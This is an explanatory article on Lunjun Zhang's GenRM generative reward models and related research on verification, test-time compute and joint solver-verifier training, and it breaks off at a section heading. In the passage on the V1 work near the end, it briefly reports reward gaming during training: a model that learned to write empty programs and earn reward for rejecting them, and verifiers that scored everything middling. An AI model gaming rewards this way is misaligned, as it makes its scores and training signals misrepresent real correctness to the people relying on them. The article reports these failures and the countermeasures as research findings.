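# Lunjun Zhang on test-time compute for verification with generative reward models

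## Choosing among sampled answers: the research before GenRM

Lunjun Zhang, a computer science PhD candidate at the University of Toronto, argues that a language model judges an answer better when it writes out its check before giving a verdict, and better still when it writes several checks and averages the results. Zhang made this case in *Generative Verifiers* (August 2024), written with Hosseini and colleagues. The method is called GenRM, short for generative reward model. Zhang led the work and ran almost all of its experiments. Co-authors Aviral Kumar and Rishabh Agarwal conceived the project.

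Zhang worked for three years at Waabi, a self-driving company, and was a student researcher at Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025. Zhang now works on language model reasoning and agents, focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), which Zhang wrote with Ryan Chen and Bradly Stadie as part of this work, combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary algorithms.

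By the summer of 2024, it was clear that language models could generate correct answers to many problems where the available methods failed to select them. GenRM was a response to this difficulty. The models in the studies below, from GPT-3 to PaLM 2 and Llama 3, are now outdated, so their scores matter here only for comparing selection methods.

### Ranking solutions and counting answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Given the same problem twice, it will usually write two different solutions, sometimes with different final answers. A simple way to improve results after training is therefore to sample many solutions and choose among them. The computation done when using a trained model is called test-time compute or inference-time compute.

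In best-of-N, the simplest version, the model independently writes N solutions to a problem. A second model, the verifier, reads the problem with each solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The system submits the solution with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) popularised the method for mathematics and introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. With N at 100, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

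Self-consistency does not use a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled multiple step-by-step solutions from a model and submitted the most common final answer. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. On GSM8K, sampling 40 solutions from Google's PaLM 540B raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. The method requires answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not apply directly to essays or proofs.

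Majority voting and best-of-N can give different results when the correct answer is rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's solutions to a problem end in the correct answer, 42, and 30% end in 36 because of one tempting misreading. Out of 100 solutions, about five will have 42 and about thirty will have 36, so majority voting picks 36. Sampling more solutions makes this worse, because the shares settle closer to 5% and 30% and 42 becomes less likely to win by chance. Best-of-N can still succeed, but only if the verifier scores at least one of the five correct solutions above all of the roughly 95 wrong ones.

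*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared voting with a verifier trained on final answers, using 100 solutions per problem. On 84 problems from two American mathematics competitions, voting solved 32.8% and the verifier 49.1%. On 45 calculus questions from a school exam, voting solved 80.0% and the verifier 68.9%. These sets are small, but the results suggest that voting is hard to beat when the most common answer is right, and that verifiers are most useful when it is wrong.

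Voting and verifier scores can be combined. A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that share a final answer and submits the answer with the highest total, so five high-scoring solutions can outweigh thirty low-scoring ones.

### Discriminative verifiers

Before GenRM, the usual verifier was discriminative, meaning a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. To build one, Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the GSM8K training problems for only two passes, because further training made its solutions too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Finally, they trained a second model on these solutions to predict the labels.

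Zhang and colleagues write the standard training objective as binary cross-entropy. Let r be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1. The loss is −log r if the solution is correct and −log(1 − r) if it is incorrect. A correct solution adds about 0.1 to the loss if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. Training therefore raises the scores of correct solutions and lowers those of incorrect ones.

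A program can do all of the labelling for this recipe, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the verifier learns to score these as correct. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which they took as a sign that the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues rather than checking the work thoroughly. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, N, up to about 400 and then fell. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of sampling wrong solutions that score very well.

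Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to mark the individual steps of 75,000 solutions, about 800,000 steps, and used these labels to train a process verifier. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. On 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, a verifier trained on final answers beat majority voting only slightly. The process verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and its lead widened as N grew. The two verifiers' training sets differed in size and make-up, so the team ran a smaller experiment with matched data, and step labels gave better results there too.

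Even with better labels, a discriminative verifier, including a process verifier, can't use extra test-time compute to score a given solution more reliably. It processes the problem and solution in a single pass and outputs numerical scores without generating text or sampling, so a second run on the same solution gives the same result. The model's size and the text's length determine how much computation goes into the judgement. Unless someone trains a larger verifier or several verifiers, extra test-time compute can only go into generating and scoring more solutions.

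### Test-time compute in the summer of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues from Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind studied how far sampling more solutions can go. They sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. This is also the score best-of-N would achieve with a perfect verifier. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude, and for many models and tasks the curve followed the form exp(aN^b), with a and b fitted to each case. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

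When a program can check the answers, higher coverage translates almost fully into better performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. However, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results on the same code.

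Mathematics problems in ordinary language have no such checker, and on these, accuracy barely improved with more samples. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same increase in samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues later released the solutions in *Monkey Business* as material for research on verification. Using this release, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports majority-vote accuracy near 43% on MATH, while coverage reaches 98%.

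The problems vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Those 44 are the problems on which large numbers of samples add coverage, and on which the correct answer is least likely to win a vote.

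A verifier that makes mistakes runs into a ceiling of its own, and Iyengar derives it for a simple case. Let p be the chance that a solution to a given problem is correct. The verifier accepts a share g of correct solutions and a share w of wrong ones, and the system submits an accepted solution at random. As N grows, the chance of success approaches

pg / (pg + (1 − p)w).

If p is 5%, g is 90% and w is 10%, the limit is 32%, even though coverage for the same problem is above 99% once N reaches 100. Drawing more samples doesn't change the 32%, but halving w, the rate of false acceptances, raises it to 49%. If the system submits the top-scoring solution, as in best-of-N, the limit is instead the share of correct solutions among those at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower.

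Not all reward models plateau in this way. OpenAI's process verifier had kept widening its lead over majority voting as N increased, whereas Brown and colleagues used an off-the-shelf reward model, highly ranked on a public leaderboard, and did not train a verifier on Llama's own solutions. The team also read 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. At least on grade-school problems, then, most of the rare correct answers were not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to identify.

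In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind asked how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They compared two uses of extra computation, testing a single model, PaLM 2-S*, on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman's team used.

One was search against a process verifier. In beam search, the model writes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best. The group first tried a verifier trained on OpenAI's public step labels and found that even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, probably because the labels were for solutions written by GPT-4, not PaLM. They then trained a new one without human labels, by completing solutions many times from each step and counting how often the result was correct. With this verifier, beam search clearly beat best-of-N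 on small budgets but often fell behind on large ones. Some of the solutions beam search favoured ended in empty repetition, and others were only one or two steps long.

The other use was revision. The group fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, so that it learned to improve on its earlier attempts. Revising in sequence narrowly beat sampling the same number of answers in parallel. But about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system needed a verifier or a vote to choose an answer from the whole sequence.

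The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five bins according to how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Easy problems gained most from revision alone, and harder ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Beam search helped on the third and fourth bins but hurt performance on the easiest two, and no method made much difference in the hardest bin. The paper's main efficiency result, a fourfold saving over best-of-N, came from choosing the best setting for each bin. With revision, 64 samples outperformed best-of-N with 256, and with search, 16 samples came close to best-of-N with 64. The saving excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which at 2,048 samples per problem is much larger than the budgets being compared. The result therefore shows what a good allocation could achieve if predicting difficulty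 took little compute.

The group also compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once, giving both the same total computation over training and use. The small model can then use 14 + 39/R times its normal inference compute on each problem, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. That is about 258 times if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times if R is 22. The small model with extra test-time compute generally did better on easy and intermediate problems, or with light use, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems, or with heavy use.

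All of this work used the additional computation to write, steer or revise solutions, and the verifier still scored each finished solution in a single pass. Lookahead search, a variant that Snell and colleagues also tested, came closest to an exception. It wrote a few steps ahead before scoring the current one, to make the score more accurate. But those extra steps continued the solution rather than checking it, and lookahead search generally did worse than the other search methods with the same amount of computation.

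Before GenRM, anyone could prompt an ordinary language model to check a solution in writing, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge, and sample as many checks as they liked. Zhang and colleagues note that on reasoning problems, such judges typically did worse than trained verifiers. The standard methods therefore offered either a verifier trained for the job or one that could use more computation on each solution, but not both. Kumar, who co-wrote the study with Snell, also co-wrote the GenRM paper, which aimed to combine the two by training a verifier to write its check as text and give its score as the probability of the word "Yes".

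## How GenRM turns more computation into better verification, 2024 to 2025

A discriminative verifier scores a solution in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. On slides for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that such verifiers miss mistakes because "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification". A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it writes a 200-token check before its verdict, it does about 200 more rounds of computation than a model that answers at once, and each round can use the results already written.

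### From one probability to an average

The simplest form of GenRM doesn't write a check. The verifier receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

p("Yes" | problem, solution, question).

To train GenRM, the team fine-tuned a language model to answer "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. A solution's score is the probability of "Yes", so the system can rank two solutions even when "Yes" is the more likely answer for both.

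GenRM-CoT adds the written check. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for step-by-step reasoning in text.) After the problem and solution comes the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The model then samples a verification rationale, v, which goes through the solution and looks for errors. Only after that does it answer the question, so its score also depends on what it has just written:

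p("Yes" | problem, solution, v, question).

A second run on the same solution can produce a different rationale and a different score. GenRM-CoT makes use of this variation by sampling K rationales, v₁ to v_K, and averaging their scores:

(1/K) × the sum, over i from 1 to K, of p("Yes" | problem, solution, vᵢ, question).

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting and use 32 votes by default, but the method averages probabilities rather than counting verdicts. Counting would treat probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 as the same vote, while averaging keeps the difference and so makes ties between solutions much rarer.

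Averaging helps because any one rationale may contain a slip, such as a miscopied number or a misread condition, and slips that differ between rationales partly cancel out. The random error of an average over K independently sampled rationales shrinks as 1/√K. Four rationales halve the error and 32 reduce it to about 18% of its original size, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

In an invented example, solution A is correct and solution B is wrong. The first rationale for A contains an arithmetic slip and gives A a score of 0.3, while the first rationale for B doesn't mention the mistake and gives B 0.6. With one rationale each, the system submits B. Three more rationales give A 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and give B 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are now 0.725 for A and 0.25 for B, so the system submits A.

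How often such reversals happen depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose rationales for a correct solution score 0.7 on average and rationales for a wrong one score 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed, the verifier will rank the pair wrongly about 17% of the time with one rationale per solution, and about 3% of the time with four. The risk is greater in best-of-N, because a single wrong solution whose rationale happens to score high can beat every correct one. Increasing K brings the average closer to the verifier's typical score for a solution, so it doesn't remove a mistake that every rationale repeats.

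The paper's examples show errors that a written check can catch. In one grade-school problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution uses $8 as the price of the pair instead of $16, so it gets a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT, which worked out the price of the bundle in its rationale, gave it 0.0015.

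A harder example, from the MATH benchmark, asks for the equation of a line given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t. The solution substitutes correctly but then simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The discriminative verifier gave it a score of 0.827, and GenRM-CoT gave it 0.438. Both had trained only on grade-school problems. A score of 0.438 is a much weaker rejection than 0.0015, and this solution would still win unless a correct one scored higher.

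A correct verdict can also come with a faulty rationale. In another example, the solution divides 90 minutes of editing by 7.5 hours of total work and gets 12% instead of 20%. GenRM-CoT rejected the solution with a score of 0.250, while the discriminative verifier gave it 0.841. But GenRM-CoT's rationale also marked the previous step as wrong, although that step's total of 7.5 hours was right.

### Rationales written with a correct solution in view

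Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable Google model than the ones they were training, to generate examples from which a verifier could learn to write checks for GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems that Cobbe's team introduced. Gemini wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and the team kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. They then prompted Gemini to grade each of these step by step, as a maths teacher would, and to finish with "Yes" or "No".

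Keeping only the rationales that reach the right verdict is one way to clean such data, but many poor rationales would survive because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The team therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that had reached the correct final answer. Gemini could find errors more easily by comparing the two solutions.

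The team then filtered the rationales by checking their verdicts against a program that compared each solution's final answer with the known one. The program sometimes rejected correct answers and accepted solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. To limit the effect of these errors, the team used a solution's rationales only if more than half of them agreed with the program. They left the reference solution out of the training input so that the verifier learned to check solutions without one, as it would have to in practice.

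With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7% when Gemini was given the reference solutions and 87.8% when it was not. Training on several rationales per solution also helped. The team suspects that this stops the verifier from learning the errors in any single rationale.

The grading prompt also shaped how the verifiers check. It labelled the reference solution "Expected Answer", and the trained verifiers write expected answers of their own. In one problem, John is 28, and Jim was half his age when Digimon came out 20 years earlier. The problem asks for Jim's age now. The solution being checked sets up the ages wrongly and concludes that Jim is 44. In its rationale, GenRM-CoT accepts the faulty setup, but then solves the problem another way, gets 24 and rejects the solution. Some of GenRM-CoT's success may therefore come from solving the problem again rather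 than finding the faulty step.

### Results with Gemma verifiers

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned verifiers from Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models, in sizes of 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. By default, the training data also included correct solutions for the model to imitate. Every verifier in a comparison chose from the same set of solutions.

The two algorithmic tasks were joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. A program wrote the training rationales for these tasks, so they contained no errors. Gemma 2B was both solver and verifier. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on longer ones. Averaged over both tasks, the solver was right 5% of the time with one attempt, and best-of-32 selection with GenRM-CoT raised this to 45.3%. This nearly matched a perfect verifier, so in almost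 all the remaining failures, none of the 32 solutions was correct.

On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each of about 1,300 test problems. Its accuracy was 73% with one attempt and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter GenRM-CoT verifier chose among the 16. The team then tested the GSM8K verifiers, which had no training on MATH, on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman's team had used. Accuracy rose from 28% with one attempt to 44.6% when a verifier chose among 32 solutions.

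These increases overstate what GenRM contributes, because they start from a single attempt, and any reasonable verifier gains something from having more solutions to choose from. Comparing GenRM with a discriminative verifier is fairer. On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions, 6.4 times fewer, and it did better at all five difficulty levels. It needed 1.5 times fewer solutions on the algorithmic tasks and only 1.2 times fewer on GSM8K, where there was little room left to improve. These ratios count only solutions, not the computation used to write 32 rationales for each one.

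### The rationale and the votes

GenRM-CoT differs from a discriminative verifier in three ways: it gives its verdict as a word, writes a rationale first, and averages the verdicts from many rationales. GenRM without a rationale, which makes only the first change, did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. Adding rationales and averaging over them improved the results substantially.

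The team measured the effect of voting on GSM8K by varying the number of votes, K, from 1 to 32. The baseline was a single greedy rationale, which the verifier writes by choosing the most probable token at each step. This is a stricter baseline than one randomly sampled rationale, since sampling sometimes picks unlikely and worse continuations. At all three model sizes, averaging beat the greedy rationale within two votes, and accuracy kept improving as K grew.

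The team also used Gemini 1.0 Pro as an LLM-as-a-judge, with a step-by-step prompt and as many rationales per solution as the trained verifiers. GenRM-CoT still did better on GSM8K at every size, down to 2 billion parameters.

The Gemma verifiers learned from rationales that Gemini had written with a correct solution in view, and the team had removed those with wrong verdicts. Gemini had neither aid when it acted as the judge, so the small verifiers were imitating better checks than it could write alone. The 3.9 points lost without reference solutions suggest that this mattered. More votes could not make up for Gemini's weaker checks, because if a judge tends to accept any solution that looks plausible, most of its 32 rationales will do the same.

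However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The team counted the judge's "Yes" and "No" verdicts but averaged GenRM-CoT's probabilities, so some of the gap may come from the judge's coarser scores.

### Voting in later verifiers

Newer models have surpassed these results. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report in *ScalePRM* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, solves 83.6% of the same 500 MATH problems with one attempt each, almost twice GenRM's best-of-32 score. Several groups have since tested whether the voting effect holds for stronger verifiers and other tasks.

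In April, *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same average to individual steps. Its verifier reasons about a step in writing and writes a short program to check it. After the program runs, the verifier gives its probability of "Yes". The team tested it on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there isn't one. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter verifiers on the benchmark's four problem sets, which range from grade-school to Olympiad level.

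| Verifier (7B) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" only, no reasoning | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM, one sample | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, eight votes | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Reasoning and code raised the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM's average score by 15.2 points, and voting added another 5.3. Voting helped least on grade-school problems and most on the hardest set. Eight votes also raised the average from 57.3 to 63.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 77.6 to 82.6 for the 32-billion one. The only decline was on GSM8K, where the smallest version fell from 52.8 to 51.3. With eight votes, the 7-billion version scored higher than a discriminative process verifier about ten times its size, which scored 78.3.

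The effect was smaller when the tasks went beyond mathematics. Also in April 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model for requests of all kinds. It writes its own criteria for each request, critiques the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10. The system then adds up the scores from several samples. The overall result across the reward-model benchmarks was 67.9 with one sample, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. But a single greedy output scored 69.9, only 1.1 points below the 32-sample result, so most of the 3.1-point gain from extra samples made up for the noise of random sampling. Using a second model to score the critiques, and discarding the worse half, raised the 32-sample result to 72.8.

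Liu and colleagues also tested a prompted judge built on the same base model. Eight votes improved it by 0.6 points when the team counted verdicts and by 1.1 when they used token probabilities, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. This supports GenRM's choices to train the verifier and keep the probabilities. But on the benchmark whose answers can be checked objectively, a discriminative reward model of the same size scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 with 32 votes and 63.2 with the filter. GenRM's advantage over discriminative verifiers on reasoning problems therefore doesn't extend to every generative reward model.

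In ScalePRM (December 2025), Rahman and colleagues used votes to make training data instead of voting at test time. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times. For each solution, the team kept one check that matched the majority verdict on every step, then trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on these checks. Compared with training on single checks without voting, this raised the ProcessBench score from 63.9 to 67.5 for a verifier that only labels steps, and from 59.8 to 65.7 for one that also writes rationales.

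Both verifiers did better than versions trained on checks written with the known answer in view, as in GenRM's recipe. Those versions scored 66.4 and 63.2. Rahman and colleagues explain that the known answer makes the checker focus on the outcome, so it accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that end incorrectly. The team also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority verdicts matched these labels on 89% of steps, and single checks matched them on 76%.

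In these tests the verifier that wrote rationales scored lower than the one that only labelled steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that verifiers need to generate tokens in order to reason. But when the team used the verifiers to reward a solver during reinforcement learning, the solver averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks with the verifier that wrote rationales and 34.0% with the one that only labelled steps.

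## Training one model to solve and to verify, 2024 to 2026

Because GenRM gives its verdict as text, the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers to do both by default, and they claim that each skill improves the other. Some training examples give the model a problem and require a correct solution, while the rest give it a problem with a finished solution and require a verdict, with or without a rationale first.

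### One loss for both tasks

Next-token prediction treats both kinds of example alike. The loss on an example is −log p, summed over the tokens of the target text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. The total loss is

L = L(verification examples) + λ × L(correct solutions).

If λ is 0, the model trains only as a verifier. The team set λ to 1/3 for the two string tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K, so verification had most of the weight in training.

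A discriminative verifier can't train on this mixture without modification, because it isn't trained to generate text. A developer could add a text output, but it would be separate from the verdict output and have its own loss. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier reward model with such an addition, whose developers used the text loss only to regularise training and discarded the text output afterwards.

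Direct preference optimization (DPO) also combines solving and verifying in one model. It trains the model on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the other. A solution's score then depends on how likely the model would be to write it, so a correct but unusual solution can score badly. A GenRM verifier, by contrast, can answer "Yes" to a solution it would almost never write. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GenRM, even without rationales, beat DPO verifiers.

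### Transfer in both directions

To test whether learning to write solutions helps a model verify them, the team compared joint training with training on verification alone (λ = 0). Joint training improved best-of-N results on all tasks, both for the verifier that answers at once and for the one that writes rationales. But too much solution data hurt. When the team varied λ for a 7-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K, intermediate values worked best.

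Learning to verify also helped with solving. Models trained on both correct solutions and verification rationales had higher coverage than models trained only on correct solutions. The increase was larger on the string tasks, where the rationales were error-free, than on GSM8K, where Gemini's rationales were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues concluded that combining the tasks is "mutually beneficial" and suggested that learning to verify deepens a model's understanding of how to solve problems.

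That is a broad conclusion to draw from small Gemma models and a few tasks. Coverage is also a generous measure of solving, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions is correct. It can rise when a model's solutions become more varied, even if a typical solution is no more likely to be correct. Cobbe's team found that long training on solutions tends to make a model's solutions too alike. Mixing in a second task might slow that loss of variety. The paper's main results also did not depend on better solving, since every verifier chose from a fixed set of solutions that it had not written.

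Training on verification may improve solving because the training texts overlap with solutions, which is a more modest explanation than deeper understanding. In the last-letter task, the rationales spell out each word with spaces between the letters, as in "J a c o b", which is direct practice in something the solver needs. On GSM8K, the rationales contain worked "expected answers", so each verification example is partly a solution. If this overlap explains the benefit, transfer should be weaker on tasks where checking and solving require different kinds of text.

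Joint training and averaging over rationales are separate techniques, so either could help even if the other did not. A verifier trained with λ = 0 can still generate 32 rationales and average their scores, and a jointly trained model can answer "Yes" or "No" without generating any.

### Reusing the solutions from reinforcement learning

Arian Hosseini and Rishabh Agarwal, who co-wrote the GenRM paper, later tested joint training without rationales. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, written with Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), they used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In the usual form of this training for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the correct solutions more likely. This produces many labelled solutions, which the new method, RL^V, reuses to train the same model to answer "Is this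 solution correct?"

The team reported that RL^V raised accuracy on MATH by over 20% with parallel sampling and made test-time compute 8 to 32 times more efficient. The baseline was a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without verifier training. It scored its own solutions when prompted with the same question, also without a rationale, so the comparison is mostly between a trained judge and an untrained one. The gain was much smaller when both models generated many solutions. With 512 solutions per problem on the 500-problem MATH set, RL^V was 4% more accurate than its baseline, which used an algorithm called Leave-One-Out PPO.

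A more useful test of GenRM's claim compared the joint model with a separate verifier trained on solutions saved from the same run. The two were about equally accurate at verification. Joint training saved the memory and expense of a second model, but it didn't improve verification, whereas adding solutions to the verifier's training data had improved it in GenRM.

The effect on solving depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With Leave-One-Out PPO, joint training improved single-attempt accuracy for models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a rise in coverage, because single-attempt accuracy doesn't assume a perfect verifier. But with GRPO, a widely used alternative, the model got worse at solving as Sareen and colleagues increased the weight on verification. Its solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%, while its verification accuracy rose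 from about 50%, which is chance on their balanced test, to about 80%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, verification accuracy improved by a similar amount, and solving accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight before declining slightly.

The team also tried giving the model a separate output for its verdict, trained as a classifier or by regression. Both versions were worse at solving and at judging than the one that gave its verdict in words, which supports GenRM's approach of expressing both tasks as text.

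### Training on one skill at a time

RL^V mixed the two tasks throughout training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, separated them to see how far each skill carries over to the other. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One version earned rewards only for correct solutions. The other also wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether its solutions were right. They balanced the judging examples between correct and incorrect solutions, and left out problems on which every attempt had failed.

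The table gives accuracy in percent. For judging, the models assessed solutions from a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Solving accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained only to solve | Judging, trained only to judge | Solving, trained only to solve | Solving, trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
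| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training the models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to verify solutions, worsened the middle one's and improved the largest one's. Training them to verify made them about as good at solving as training them to solve did, and their solutions were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 1,152 tokens after training to verify, compared with 4,458 after training to solve.

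Chen and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, although it nearly disappears at 7 billion parameters, with judging scores of 68.8 and 69.5. The average solving scores also combine results that differ widely between tests. The largest model did better on MATH after judging practice, with 74.7% against 70.9%, but worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 11.7% against 18.1%. For the smallest model, solving practice was a weak baseline. Its majority-vote accuracy on MATH was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after judging practice.

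In a further experiment, the team took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the 7-billion-parameter models to continue. The version trained to judge recovered and reached the right answer significantly more often than the other two. This suggests that practice at judging might help a solver notice errors partway through a solution, which final-answer rewards may not teach well.

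These results support GenRM's claim that learning to verify can improve solving. They qualify its claim that learning to solve can improve verification, but don't refute it, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues added solutions to the training of a model that was also learning to verify, and compared it with one that learned only to verify. Chen and colleagues trained a model on solving alone and compared it with the same model without that training. Solution data may therefore help a model that is learning to verify, even if training on solving alone doesn't produce a verifier.

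In this study, the experiment closest to GenRM's mixture trained models on both solving and judging within each step. From the smallest model to the largest, average solving accuracy was 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% when training on solving alone, so mixing helped the smallest model and hurt the largest. Alternating between phases of solving and judging did better, with 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training in the judging phases. The team didn't report how well the mixed models judged, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding solutions to the training data improves a verifier.

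### Comparing solutions in pairs

In *V1* (March 2026), Singh, Li and colleagues, again including Sareen, extended joint training to programming. Their model reads two solutions side by side and gives each a score from 1 to 10, instead of scoring each one alone. The team argues that a score given in isolation has no fixed scale. In one of their examples, a model scoring 16 programs separately gave 12 of them full marks, although only four were correct.

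They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems with test suites. For a fair comparison, every method generated eight texts per problem in each round. The baseline wrote eight solutions, while the joint model wrote four solutions and four judgements. The joint model was still more accurate than the baseline when each gave one answer, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and by 8.7 on CodeContests. Training the baseline for longer with fewer solutions per problem didn't close the gap. This is the clearest evidence so far for GenRM's claim that learning to verify also improves solving, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

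Singh and colleagues also trained a joint model that scored solutions one at a time. With 16 solutions to choose from, the pairwise model beat it by 6.5 to 7.3 points on the three benchmarks. This gap reflects differences in both training and selection method. But the jointly trained pairwise model still did better than the solving-only baseline when both used pairwise selection.

Joint reinforcement learning caused problems that GenRM's fixed training data had avoided. At first, the verifier could earn a decent reward by giving every solution a middling score, so the team rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one model was rewarded for both solving and verifying, it could also collapse into writing empty programs and earning rewards for rejecting them. This could happen when the training included pairs of two wrong solutions, and the team prevented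 it by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

A version that learned to judge from solutions collected before training did worse on all three benchmarks than one that judged its own latest solutions. A solver's mistakes change as it improves, so a verifier trained only on its earlier mistakes may miss later ones.

### Proofs and software repair

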